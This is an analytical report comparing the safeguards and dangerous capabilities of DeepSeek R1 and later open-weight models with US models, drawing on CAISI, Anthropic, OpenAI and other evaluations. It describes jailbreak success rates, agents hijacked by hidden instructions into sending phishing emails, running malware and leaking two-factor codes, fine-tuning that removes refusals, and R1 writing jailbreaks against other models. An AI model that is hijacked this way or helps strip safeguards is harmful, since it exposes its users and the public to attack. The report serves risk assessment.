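The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, published a much broader evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. The centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the report the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading US models.

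CAISI compared R1, the updated R1-0528, and the newer DeepSeek-V3.1 with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the US models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies. According to the summary in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but with a common jailbreak it still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

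CAISI also tested how easily AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sorting email for a user, could be hijacked by instructions hidden in the material they read. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that in one of these tests R1 tried to leak two-factor authentication codes 37% of the time, against 4% for US models.

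Hijacking is a different problem from misuse uplift. The victim is the person or company using DeepSeek's model, and the attacker doesn't need a copy of it. The 12-fold difference is a good reason for businesses to be careful about building agents on R1, but it doesn't mean that R1 makes attackers more capable.

The best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every capability benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Ticong reports scores of 40% for V3.1 and 74% for GPT-5. A would-be hacker would find DeepSeek's models more compliant but less skilled than the best closed models. NIST also reported that one US model performed about as well as V3.1 at 35% lower cost. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

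The 94% and 8% figures may not be comparable. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights, but this can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. When CAISI tested a later Chinese model, it ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and left the US providers' filters on for the safeguard tests. If it did the same in 2025, the 8% reflects filters as well as training. The comparison would still fairly show what a misuser faces, but it would exaggerate the difference between the models themselves.

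The result does not cleanly separate open from closed models, because the US group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model. NIST gives a single figure for the group, while Ticong reports a range of 5% to 12%. If gpt-oss was among the models in that range, developers can train an open-weight model to resist common jailbreaks about as well as a closed one, and DeepSeek's result reflects its safety training more than open weights in general. Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models, calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford wrongly accuses NIST of comparing DeepSeek with no other open models, but he rightly criticizes the absence of Llama and Mistral. Including them could have shown whether DeepSeek was unusual among the open-weight models people were already using.

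The government presented the findings as a national victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI also tested how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the US ones. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI was more cautious, warning that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model was not a claim that it was superior, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

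Hartford calls the whole report a "political hit piece" and objects that outsiders can't reproduce the private benchmarks. The objection is partly valid for the closest comparisons, but it matters less for the jailbreak result, because DeepSeek's own test produced a similar failure rate of 85.9% and DeepSeek had no motive to make R1 look bad.

### What refusal rates measure

Refusal rates are most informative about people who use a model without modifying it. Someone with no technical skill may give up if a chatbot refuses to answer a dangerous question. The rates also describe how a hosted service behaves, if the testers use the service itself with its filters on. DeepSeek's two sets of figures for R1 show how much a hosted service and a downloaded copy of the same model can differ.

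But refusals depend heavily on how requests are worded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese open-weight model refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, but refused none of ten practical tasks that involved developing working exploits and were presented without malicious framing. The number of messages also affects the results. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), another Cisco report, compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over a conversation, and the two methods ranked the models differently. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% over a conversation, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.1% to 73.4%.

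A refusal rate also doesn't measure how good the answers are. In a typical test, a judge decides whether the model complied and perhaps how specific its answer was. CAISI notes that its biology test for GLM-5.2 "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", and found that jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed. Wrong instructions would count as a safeguard failure even though they might be useless to an attacker. None of the R1 tests above had a control group either, so they don't measure how much more a person would achieve with R1 than with a search engine.

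The largest gap in the evidence on open-weight models concerns modified copies. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, along with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. All four initially refused almost every plain harmful request. After the researchers trained them further, all four scored above 80% on a measure of how harmful their answers were. Only the makers of the closed models could restrict or monitor such training.

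Murphy and colleagues also produced a version of the distilled model that refused only 1.7% of requests and had a harmfulness score above 93%. They read its answers and found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. It was the most dangerous version by the usual measures, but it was probably less useful to an attacker than a version with a lower score.

A model can reliably refuse plain requests and still have almost no protection against misuse. The research group FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a successor to DeepSeek-R1, blocked every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. But low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, and one public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. CAISI accordingly treats the results of prompt-based tests as a lower bound on how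 easily people can misuse an open-weight model.

### How much R1 changed

Cisco's 96% figure for Llama 3.1 405B implies that R1 changed very little for a persistent attacker, who could already get an answer to nearly any request from an open-weight model released six months earlier. That rate also leaves almost no room for a later model to do worse, so this test could not have detected a large change even if R1's safeguards were much weaker.

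In DeepSeek's test with ready-made jailbreaks, R1 was more than twice as likely as V3 or Qwen2.5 to give an unsafe answer. R1 may therefore have made misuse easier for people who would try one jailbreak from the internet and then stop. However, DeepSeek didn't include Llama 3.1 405B in this test, and Llama's weak result in the Cisco test suggests that it might have been closer to R1 than to the other two.

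R1's weak refusals gave little advantage to anyone willing to use a modified model, because Palisade had already shown with Llama 3 70B that removing safety training cost almost nothing.

R1 could also help people attack other models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* shows that it can write jailbreaks that work on itself and on two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. But Sabbaghi and colleagues had already used much older open-weight models, Vicuna and Mixtral, to write jailbreaks, so this ability was not new. If R1 gave misusers something substantially new, it was more likely the quality of its answers, which Anthropic and others examined in separate capability tests.

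## Tests of how much dangerous capability DeepSeek-R1 had

In an interview published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that R1 had done worse than basically any other model in his company's tests on biological weapons, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information". He also said that he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but that they might be later that year or the next.

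According to Amodei, Anthropic tests whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that isn't on Google or easy to find in textbooks, so its baseline is close to the one Meta used for its human trials. Amodei didn't say how much of R1's information was correct or how much went beyond that baseline. He also argued that a model's power matters more for security than whether its weights are public. In his view, a weak model is no concern either way, but a very powerful one should not reach China through theft or open release.

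### Anthropic's scores for R1 and R1-0528

*Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), which Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy submitted to a House committee on China that June, compared the original R1 and its May update, R1-0528, with several Claude models. In one set of tests, on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, R1 scored about 17 out of 100 and R1-0528 about 22. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, scored about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4, released the same month as R1-0528, scored over 80. On most of Anthropic's other biological tests, R1-0528 did no better than the company's October 2024 model.

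DeepSeek's update, R1-0528, improved more at hacking. Anthropic tested both versions on ten difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a flaw in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The original R1 solved none of them more than about 80% of the time. R1-0528 solved three every time and another about 40% of the time, up from 0% for the original. It still solved the challenges about 20% less often than Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's October 2024 model did better than it on six of the ten.

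However, on the hardest questions in a test about biological weaponization, both R1 models outperformed human experts and the newest Claude models. Clark called this an interesting exception but did not explain it. If Anthropic marked refusals as wrong answers, the Claude models might have lost points by declining questions they could have answered.

Anthropic also counted refusals on 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12 and so still answered about half. If R1-0528 and the Claude models were equally likely to refuse, gaps this large would occur by chance only about one to three times in a hundred, so the difference is probably real despite the small number of questions.

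In September 2025 Clark answered committee members' follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record* (2025). He wrote that R1 had "temporarily narrowed" the US lead over Chinese developers from 18 months to 6. He also wrote that R1-0528 had made limited progress on biology, and that neither R1 model had capabilities "that would create materially new national security risks".

Clark testified that Anthropic found the original R1 about as capable overall as Claude Sonnet 3.5, a closed model it had released in June 2024. By that measure, R1 let people download roughly the capability that Anthropic's customers had been using for seven months, but without the company's controls. The six-month figure can't show how much R1 added to what people could download, because it describes the gap between two countries' developers.

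Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Clark used these results to argue for stricter export controls on computer chips. The tests are private, so developers cannot train their models to pass them, but outsiders cannot check the results either. Clark's opening statement said that DeepSeek's systems "exhibit the same risks" as Anthropic's own, which is hard to reconcile with 22 points against more than 80. His later conclusion that R1 created no materially new risk is easier to trust, because a company trying to exaggerate the danger from a Chinese rival would have had little reason to write it.

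### How R1 could have no blocks and add no new risk

A refusal matters only if the answer would have helped. The number of useful answers an attacker gets from a model is roughly:

useful answers = questions asked × share answered × share of answers that are correct and add to what the attacker already has

A model with almost no safeguards can be less dangerous than a more capable one that refuses half the time. Suppose that a weak model answers 20 of 24 dangerous questions, as R1-0528 did, and that 10% of its answers are correct and new to the attacker. The attacker gets two useful answers. If a stronger model answers only 12 of the questions, but 60% of its answers are correct and new, the attacker gets about seven. The percentages for useful answers are invented for illustration.

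The same arithmetic explains why Amodei was still worried. If the weak model refused nothing, its useful answers would rise only from 2 to 2.4. If its developer raised the share of useful answers to 60% without changing the refusals, the attacker would get 12 useful answers. Weak safeguards therefore add little risk when few of a model's answers are useful, but they add more as the model improves. With open weights, users can remove the refusals anyway, so the share of useful answers matters most.

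Clark's phrase "materially new" also doesn't rule out that R1 gives attackers some help. In the same document, he wrote that an uninhibited model such as R1-0528 could improve the workflows of people seeking to do harm. Both statements would be consistent with a model that saves attackers time on things they could already do. He didn't say whether he was comparing R1 with the web, earlier open models or closed ones.

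### DeepSeek's own risk assessment

DeepSeek published its jailbreak results in a safety report in September 2025, with the *Nature* version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper. The company also compared R1 with the same five models on six public safety benchmarks, which covered subjects such as self-harm, social bias and assistance with crime.

R1 averaged 95.0% for safety on the six benchmarks with DeepSeek's filter and 85.9% without it, while the other models averaged between 92.2% and 96.3%. The entire drop came from HarmBench, the set of harmful requests that Cisco also used. All six models averaged between about 95.6% and 97.8% on the other five benchmarks, which are evidently too easy to separate R1 from models that resist jailbreaks much better.

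DeepSeek also translated its own questions into 50 languages, for a total of 9,330 questions. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 earned 74.2% of the available points without the filter and 85.9% with it, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even without the filter, R1 scored at least 60% in every language.

DeepSeek concluded that R1's inherent safety was "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek's results for plain questions support the comparison, but in its jailbreak test R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The results of *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* also favour GPT-4o.

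DeepSeek advises companies that host R1 to add a filter like its own, and provides the instructions it gives V3 for reviewing suspicious conversations. Hosts can adapt the safety standards in those instructions to their own needs. An attacker who runs a private copy has no reason to add a filter, and DeepSeek acknowledged that such an attacker could also train away the model's built-in protections.

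The assessment measures whether R1's answers are safe, not whether its unsafe answers would work. It includes no test of biological laboratory skill or hacking. Three months earlier, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) had listed DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and Alibaba as developers that had released no information about testing their models for biological risk, and the September assessment did not fill that gap. According to a DeepSeek statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company's training-data filters target hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and potential infringement. The list doesn't mention hazardous biology or chemistry, so there is no sign that DeepSeek tried to keep such knowledge out of its models.

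### Independent scores in biology and hacking

In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which compared 18 models. They included R1-0528, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B, another open-weight model that was available before R1.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B | R1-0528 | Best closed model tested | Human experts |
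|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 2.5% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 22.5% | none given |
| Simulated cyberattacks (PACEBench) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 41.7% | none given |
| Laboratory troubleshooting, multiple choice (ProtocolQA) | 45.4% | 39.8% | 76.9% | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 12.0% | 18.2% | 20.9% | 45.1% | 38.4% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 85.1% | 81.3% | 86.3% | 87.7% | 60.5% |
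| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 69.4% | 64.5% | 78.9% | 79.4% | 43.3% |

Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. R1-0528 solved ten and Llama 3.1 405B solved one. If the two models were equally capable, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred tests. R1-0528 solved one more exercise than the best closed models, which is too small a difference to show that it is more capable. Competition records show how long the fastest team took on each exercise, which allows a rough comparison with humans. Nearly all the exercises that any model solved had taken the fastest team less than 11 minutes. R1-0528 was one of only two models to solve an exercise that had taken the fastest team 42 minutes.

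PACEBench is closer to a real attack because the model works on its own against active defences, networks of several machines, and computers that may have no exploitable flaw. R1-0528 did better than any other open-weight model, but every closed model beat it, including GPT-4o, which scored 16.7%. In the hardest scenario, the model had to break into one network and use it to reach another. R1-0528 got into the first computer but no further, and none of the 18 models completed the attack.

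In biology, R1-0528 was nearly as good as human experts at choosing the right fix for a failed experiment from a list. But on BioLP-Bench, where a model must find the mistake that would make a protocol fail, it scored little more than half as well as the experts. The knowledge tests are less informative because every model beat the human experts on them, including a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters, and the biology experts were two people who worked without reference materials.

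The laboratory also found good evidence that reasoning made models better at hacking and troubleshooting. It ran Qwen3 32B, a newer Alibaba model, with reasoning mode off and then on. The model's score rose from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench and from 46.3% to 63.0% on ProtocolQA. The weights were the same each time, so the gain can't have come from additional knowledge. Similarly, R1's advantage over Llama 3.1 405B is large on problems that take several steps and almost absent on the test of hazardous biology knowledge.

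These scores are for the May update, R1-0528, not the model DeepSeek released in January. Anthropic found that R1-0528 improved most on coding tasks such as the hacking challenges, so the January model would probably have solved fewer than ten of the Cybench exercises. The biology scores are probably a better guide to the original R1, since Anthropic found little change there. But the Shanghai researchers ran most tests only once and made little effort to draw out the models' best performance, so a determined user might get better results.

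### What the scores say about real attacks

Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers' biological tests in June 2025. They argued that a model that does badly on a benchmark probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, because benchmarks leave out most of the complications of real work. By this reasoning, R1's low score of 17 points on Anthropic's pandemic tests is more informative than its high score for hazardous knowledge, provided that Anthropic's testing drew out the model's full ability.

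They objected to two of the tests that the Shanghai laboratory used. Many of the WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz. ProtocolQA uses published protocols with artificial errors inserted, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI rewrote 108 of the ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers. The median score among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%, compared with 79.0% for experts on the original version. R1-0528's near-expert score on the multiple-choice version therefore doesn't mean that it could diagnose a failed experiment as well as an expert could without a list of options.

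Ho and Berg put more trust in the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory problems whose answers are supposed to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The test takes place on a screen, though, so it can't show whether a beginner could carry out the model's advice by hand or get access to a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg thought sceptics somewhat overstate these physical obstacles, because not all practical knowledge is manual and many people already have access to laboratories.

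Private test results are hard to interpret when developers don't explain the scoring. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score people achieved with only the internet, which was 25%. Ho and Berg pointed out that this would require a score of 125%, and that Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could exceed 100%. Anthropic explained its figures for R1 even less. Clark told Congress the scores on the pandemic tests but not the number of questions, how answers were marked or how human experts did. The ranking of the models is probably sound, but readers can't tell what a score of 22, or of 80, would mean for someone trying to make a weapon.

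Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought the possibility plausible enough that Anthropic was largely right to take precautions. They recommended trials in real laboratories, while warning that these could overstate the risk by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it by giving participants less time than an attacker would have.

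### The warning about a "DeepSeek for bioweapons"

Steven Adler, who previously led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, was more worried about R1's successors than about R1. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (May 2025), he wrote that R1 had posed little specific risk because it had matched o1's general reasoning, not a dangerous skill. But DeepSeek had matched o1 only four months after OpenAI previewed it. Anthropic had just announced that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological weapons. Adler expected other developers to reach the same level soon. If one of them was outside the United States and published the weights, American law would have little influence over the release.

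Adler himself considered the objections that few people want to attack others with biological weapons and that getting the materials may be harder than getting the knowledge. He answered that Anthropic had included acquiring materials in its tests, and that assuming the company's assessment was wrong would be neither safe nor especially realistic.

The best reply to his timetable is that a four-month lag in one field is weak evidence for a four-month lag in another. DeepSeek caught up with o1 quickly in mathematics and general reasoning, but Anthropic's tests suggest that it was much further behind in biology. R1-0528 came out in the same month as Claude Sonnet 4 but scored about a quarter as much on the pandemic tests, and less than half as much as a Claude model that was three months older. Anthropic had also said only that it could not rule out the danger from Claude Opus 4, which is a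 reason for caution but doesn't show that a copy of the model would let an amateur build a weapon.

This reply is more about when the danger might arrive than whether it will. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a successor to R1, scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.1% for human experts. Open weights now contain the kind of practical virology knowledge that Adler was worried about, although a written test can't show how much that knowledge helps an amateur in a laboratory.

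### How much R1 added to open weights

People who wanted to misuse an open-weight model in January 2025 already had Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5. R1 gave them few new facts but was much better at working through problems. The Shanghai laboratory's tests compared R1-0528 with the better of those two models on each test. R1-0528 scored about one percentage point higher on hazardous biology knowledge and less than three points higher on BioLP-Bench, a difference small enough to be chance. The gains were much larger in multiple-choice troubleshooting, where the score rose from 45.4% to 76.9%, and in hacking, where the number of exercises solved rose from three to ten. Part of the hacking gain came with the May update.

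R1 differed less from earlier open-weight models in its willingness to answer dangerous questions. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also tested models on 600 prompts about biological hazards. R1-0528, an update to R1, refused 50.4% of them, compared with 57.4% for Llama 3.1 405B and 33.2% for Qwen2.5 72B. The original R1 may have refused less often than the update, but open-weight models that answered many dangerous questions already existed. R1's improvement in reasoning was newer, and users could not have produced it by stripping the safety training from an older model, as they could a low refusal rate.

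## OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with DeepSeek-R1 and other open models

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. To judge how much the larger model would add to the danger from open weights, OpenAI compared it with R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update of R1, and with two newer Chinese models. Meta had compared Llama 3.1 405B with other open models only in automated tests, but OpenAI made its comparison a main part of its case for release and included a version of gpt-oss that it had made as dangerous as it could.

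OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. The gpt-oss scores mostly support this. The main exception is a test of laboratory troubleshooting, where gpt-oss scored higher than all the other open models compared. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with other open models on hacking.

### The worst-case model and its rivals

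In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first criticized the developers of earlier models, including Llama 3, for reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests, when a determined attacker would modify the model first. The OpenAI researchers therefore trained gpt-oss-120b further to stop it refusing and to make one version as capable as possible at biology and another at hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

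The researchers wanted to know how these worst-case models compared with existing ones and whether they came near the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 was at first the main open model compared with gpt-oss. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and OpenAI added both, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. The closed model in the comparison was a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse biology questions. Wallace and colleagues used it to represent the most an attacker could already get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

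For gpt-oss, OpenAI gave more weight to comparison with existing technology than it had in earlier releases, because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public.

### Results in biology

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. The tacit-knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn only by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves. The long-answer test requires detailed responses about the stages of creating a biological threat. A language model grades these responses against a rubric. OpenAI wrote both tests with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous pathogens.

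The other two tests cover troubleshooting. The written-answer version of ProtocolQA uses published procedures. For TroubleshootingBench, which was new, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used in their own laboratories, introduced a mistake, and described the failed result. These procedures are not online, so a model can't look up the correct version.

| Test (scores in %) | Released gpt-oss | Worst-case gpt-oss | R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | o3 | Human experts |
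|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long answers | 0.0 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

In the results shown here, the worst-case model and o3 could browse the web, while the released model and the three open rivals could not.

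The expert scores were calculated in two ways. On the tacit-knowledge test, 80% is the score for the answers that most experts chose. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model scored higher than that. On TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts.

Wallace and colleagues used these results to make two comparisons. The first, between the released model without browsing and the other open models, shows what gpt-oss adds for people who use it unmodified. On most tests, at least one other model scored at or near its level. Kimi K2 scored almost 7 points higher on tacit knowledge, and the released model scored zero on long answers because it refused to answer. But the released model scored higher than all the others on both troubleshooting tests, by about 3 points on ProtocolQA and 5 on TroubleshootingBench.

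OpenAI also compared the worst-case gpt-oss model with the same three open models, a comparison more relevant to a skilled attacker. The worst-case model was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. Qwen3 and R1-0528 scored higher on long answers, but the differences were within the margin of error. The worst-case model had a statistically significant lead over all three only on TroubleshootingBench, where its 7-point lead amounts to about four more correct answers out of 52.

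If R1-0528 had been the only other open model in the comparison, the worst-case model would have led by 7 points on the tacit knowledge test. Including Kimi K2 reduced the lead to 1 point. R1-0528 remained the strongest of the other open models on both troubleshooting tests, so the newer models did not change the baseline there.

The worst-case model scored below o3 on both troubleshooting tests and about the same on long answers. The researchers wrote that it scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, but their chart shows it one point below, and the model card also ranks o3 first on that test. A one-point difference is too small to matter.

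### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biotechnology risks, on four further tests. They cover practical virology, knowledge needed to work with particular pathogens, common molecular biology methods, and expertise that only a few specialists have. Wallace and colleagues report that the worst-case versions performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing.

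gpt-oss led on only three of the four tests. In the researchers' chart, R1 with browsing scores about 8 points higher than the fully trained worst-case gpt-oss model on virology, and 3 to 5 points lower on each of the other three. The average gpt-oss lead over all four tests is only about 1 point, so the quoted range seems to describe just the three tests where it was ahead.

The version of R1 used in SecureBio's browsing comparison is also uncertain. To estimate what an open model could do with web access, OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that its maker had implied was built on R1. OpenAI supports this with statements from January and February 2025, before R1-0528 existed. Perplexity may have switched to R1-0528 later, but the cited statements don't show that it did.

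According to the model card, SecureBio's overall verdict was that the worst-case model was generally better than an untuned R1-0528 but had less reliability and depth than o3. The verdict also covered tasks such as biological design and manual attempts to elicit dangerous help. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were available, so OpenAI relied on its own tests to conclude that both were competitive with worst-case gpt-oss.

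### Results in hacking

The hacking tests used capture-the-flag exercises, like those Anthropic had given R1, and five "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On professional-level exercises, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, including the worst-case hacking model, which scored 3 percentage points lower. No model, including o3, completed any cyber range unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that the models had some success when given hints, but OpenAI's model card reports none.

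The extra training improved the score on professional exercises slightly, but within the margin of error. Removing refusals could not help because the released model had never refused these tasks, and web browsing produced useful information in only 4% of attempts. Most failures happened because the model gave up too early, mismanaged its time or used its tools badly, and had little to do with knowledge of hacking. Training on more hacking exercises does little to fix these faults, but a model that is better at long tasks in general might avoid them.

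OpenAI ran each model 16 times on every exercise and reported the share of exercises it would solve at least once in 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to avoid detection on a live system.

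OpenAI used o3 as the only baseline for hacking, reasoning that even the most capable models it had released were well below the High threshold. The results therefore help assess absolute risk but do not show how much gpt-oss added to what open-weight models could already do. A comparison with other open models was feasible, since the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had published hacking scores for R1-0528 and other open models the month before.

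### How the unequal treatment affects the estimate

OpenAI gave worst-case training only to gpt-oss. It used jailbreaks to get past the other open models' refusals but did not train them further or give them web access in its own tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other models' worst-case abilities and say they lacked the capacity to train every model.

The effect on the measured lead is:

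measured lead = true lead + gains the rivals missed − gains gpt-oss missed

The true lead of gpt-oss is the difference that would remain if a skilled attacker had got the most out of every model. OpenAI made little effort to improve the rival models, so they probably had more room to improve than gpt-oss did. If so, the study overstates how much gpt-oss added, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. Qwen3 matched the worst-case gpt-oss on long answers without extra training, so giving it the same training could only strengthen the case that gpt-oss added nothing there.

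OpenAI also tested a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused but had no web access or special biology training. Comparing this version with the rival models is fairer, because OpenAI tested them under similar conditions. The table shows how many percentage points each version of gpt-oss scored above the best open rival on each test. A minus sign means that gpt-oss scored lower.

| Test | Best open rival | Worst-case gpt-oss | gpt-oss under similar conditions |
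|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Kimi K2 | +1.1 | −7.6 |
| Long answers | Qwen3 Thinking | −5.3 | −14.3 |
| ProtocolQA | R1-0528 | +4.4 | −1.3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | R1-0528 | +7.3 | +5.3 |

Under similar conditions, gpt-oss is clearly behind R1-0528 on two tests and roughly level on ProtocolQA, but it keeps most of its lead on TroubleshootingBench. The full worst-case treatment raised gpt-oss's TroubleshootingBench score by only 2 points over the version without refusals, so R1-0528 would have had to benefit far more from the same treatment to catch up. The release of gpt-oss therefore probably added some ability to diagnose failed experiments. This may matter more than the other scores, because novices are likely to need such help in the laboratory.

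The rival models could still have gained more or less than gpt-oss did. SecureBio's results suggest that R1, at least, could have gained a good deal. It averaged about 39% on the four tests without browsing, and the Perplexity product averaged about 46%. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found that removing safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models substantially increased their dangerous capabilities, and that the effect grew with model size, up to 405 billion parameters. Part of that increase must come from the models no longer refusing, and OpenAI had already used jailbreaks to get around refusals. The result therefore supports the direction of the bias but doesn't show how large it was in OpenAI's study.

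The last term in the formula works in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have brought out all of gpt-oss's capabilities. Their training data were small and left out some skills, and their tools were simple. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, and an attacker might put some of it back. To check how much the filtering mattered, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been filtered in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues thought this might mean that attackers could not gain much quickly by restoring the material. The result also suggests that the filtering had done little to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology.

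### Why this does not settle absolute risk

The full worst-case version of gpt-oss scored 8.7 points higher on tacit knowledge than the version without refusals. If Kimi K2 gained as much from the same treatment, it would score about 83%, above the experts' consensus answers. The lead of gpt-oss would disappear, and its marginal risk would fall. But the estimate of absolute risk would rise, because a model that anyone could already download would be more capable than OpenAI had measured.

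To assess absolute risk, OpenAI relied mainly on a comparison with o3. It had already judged that o3 was below the High threshold in biology, and the worst-case gpt-oss did no better overall, so gpt-oss should be below it too. This reasoning depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt, who writes about AI safety, put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High at perhaps 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. He guessed that the release would cause around 2,000 extra deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, and more if no other developer were releasing comparable or less safe models. He still thought it would save more lives than it took in the longer term. These are one person's rough estimates, but they show that someone can accept a small marginal risk and still expect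 serious harm.

The month before, OpenAI had begun treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. OpenAI left it out of the published comparison, so readers can't see how far the worst-case gpt-oss was from a model treated as High. Wallace and colleagues caution developers to consider absolute risk as well, since small increases over a series of releases could add up to dangerous levels.

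### Noise, stand-in tasks and missing comparisons

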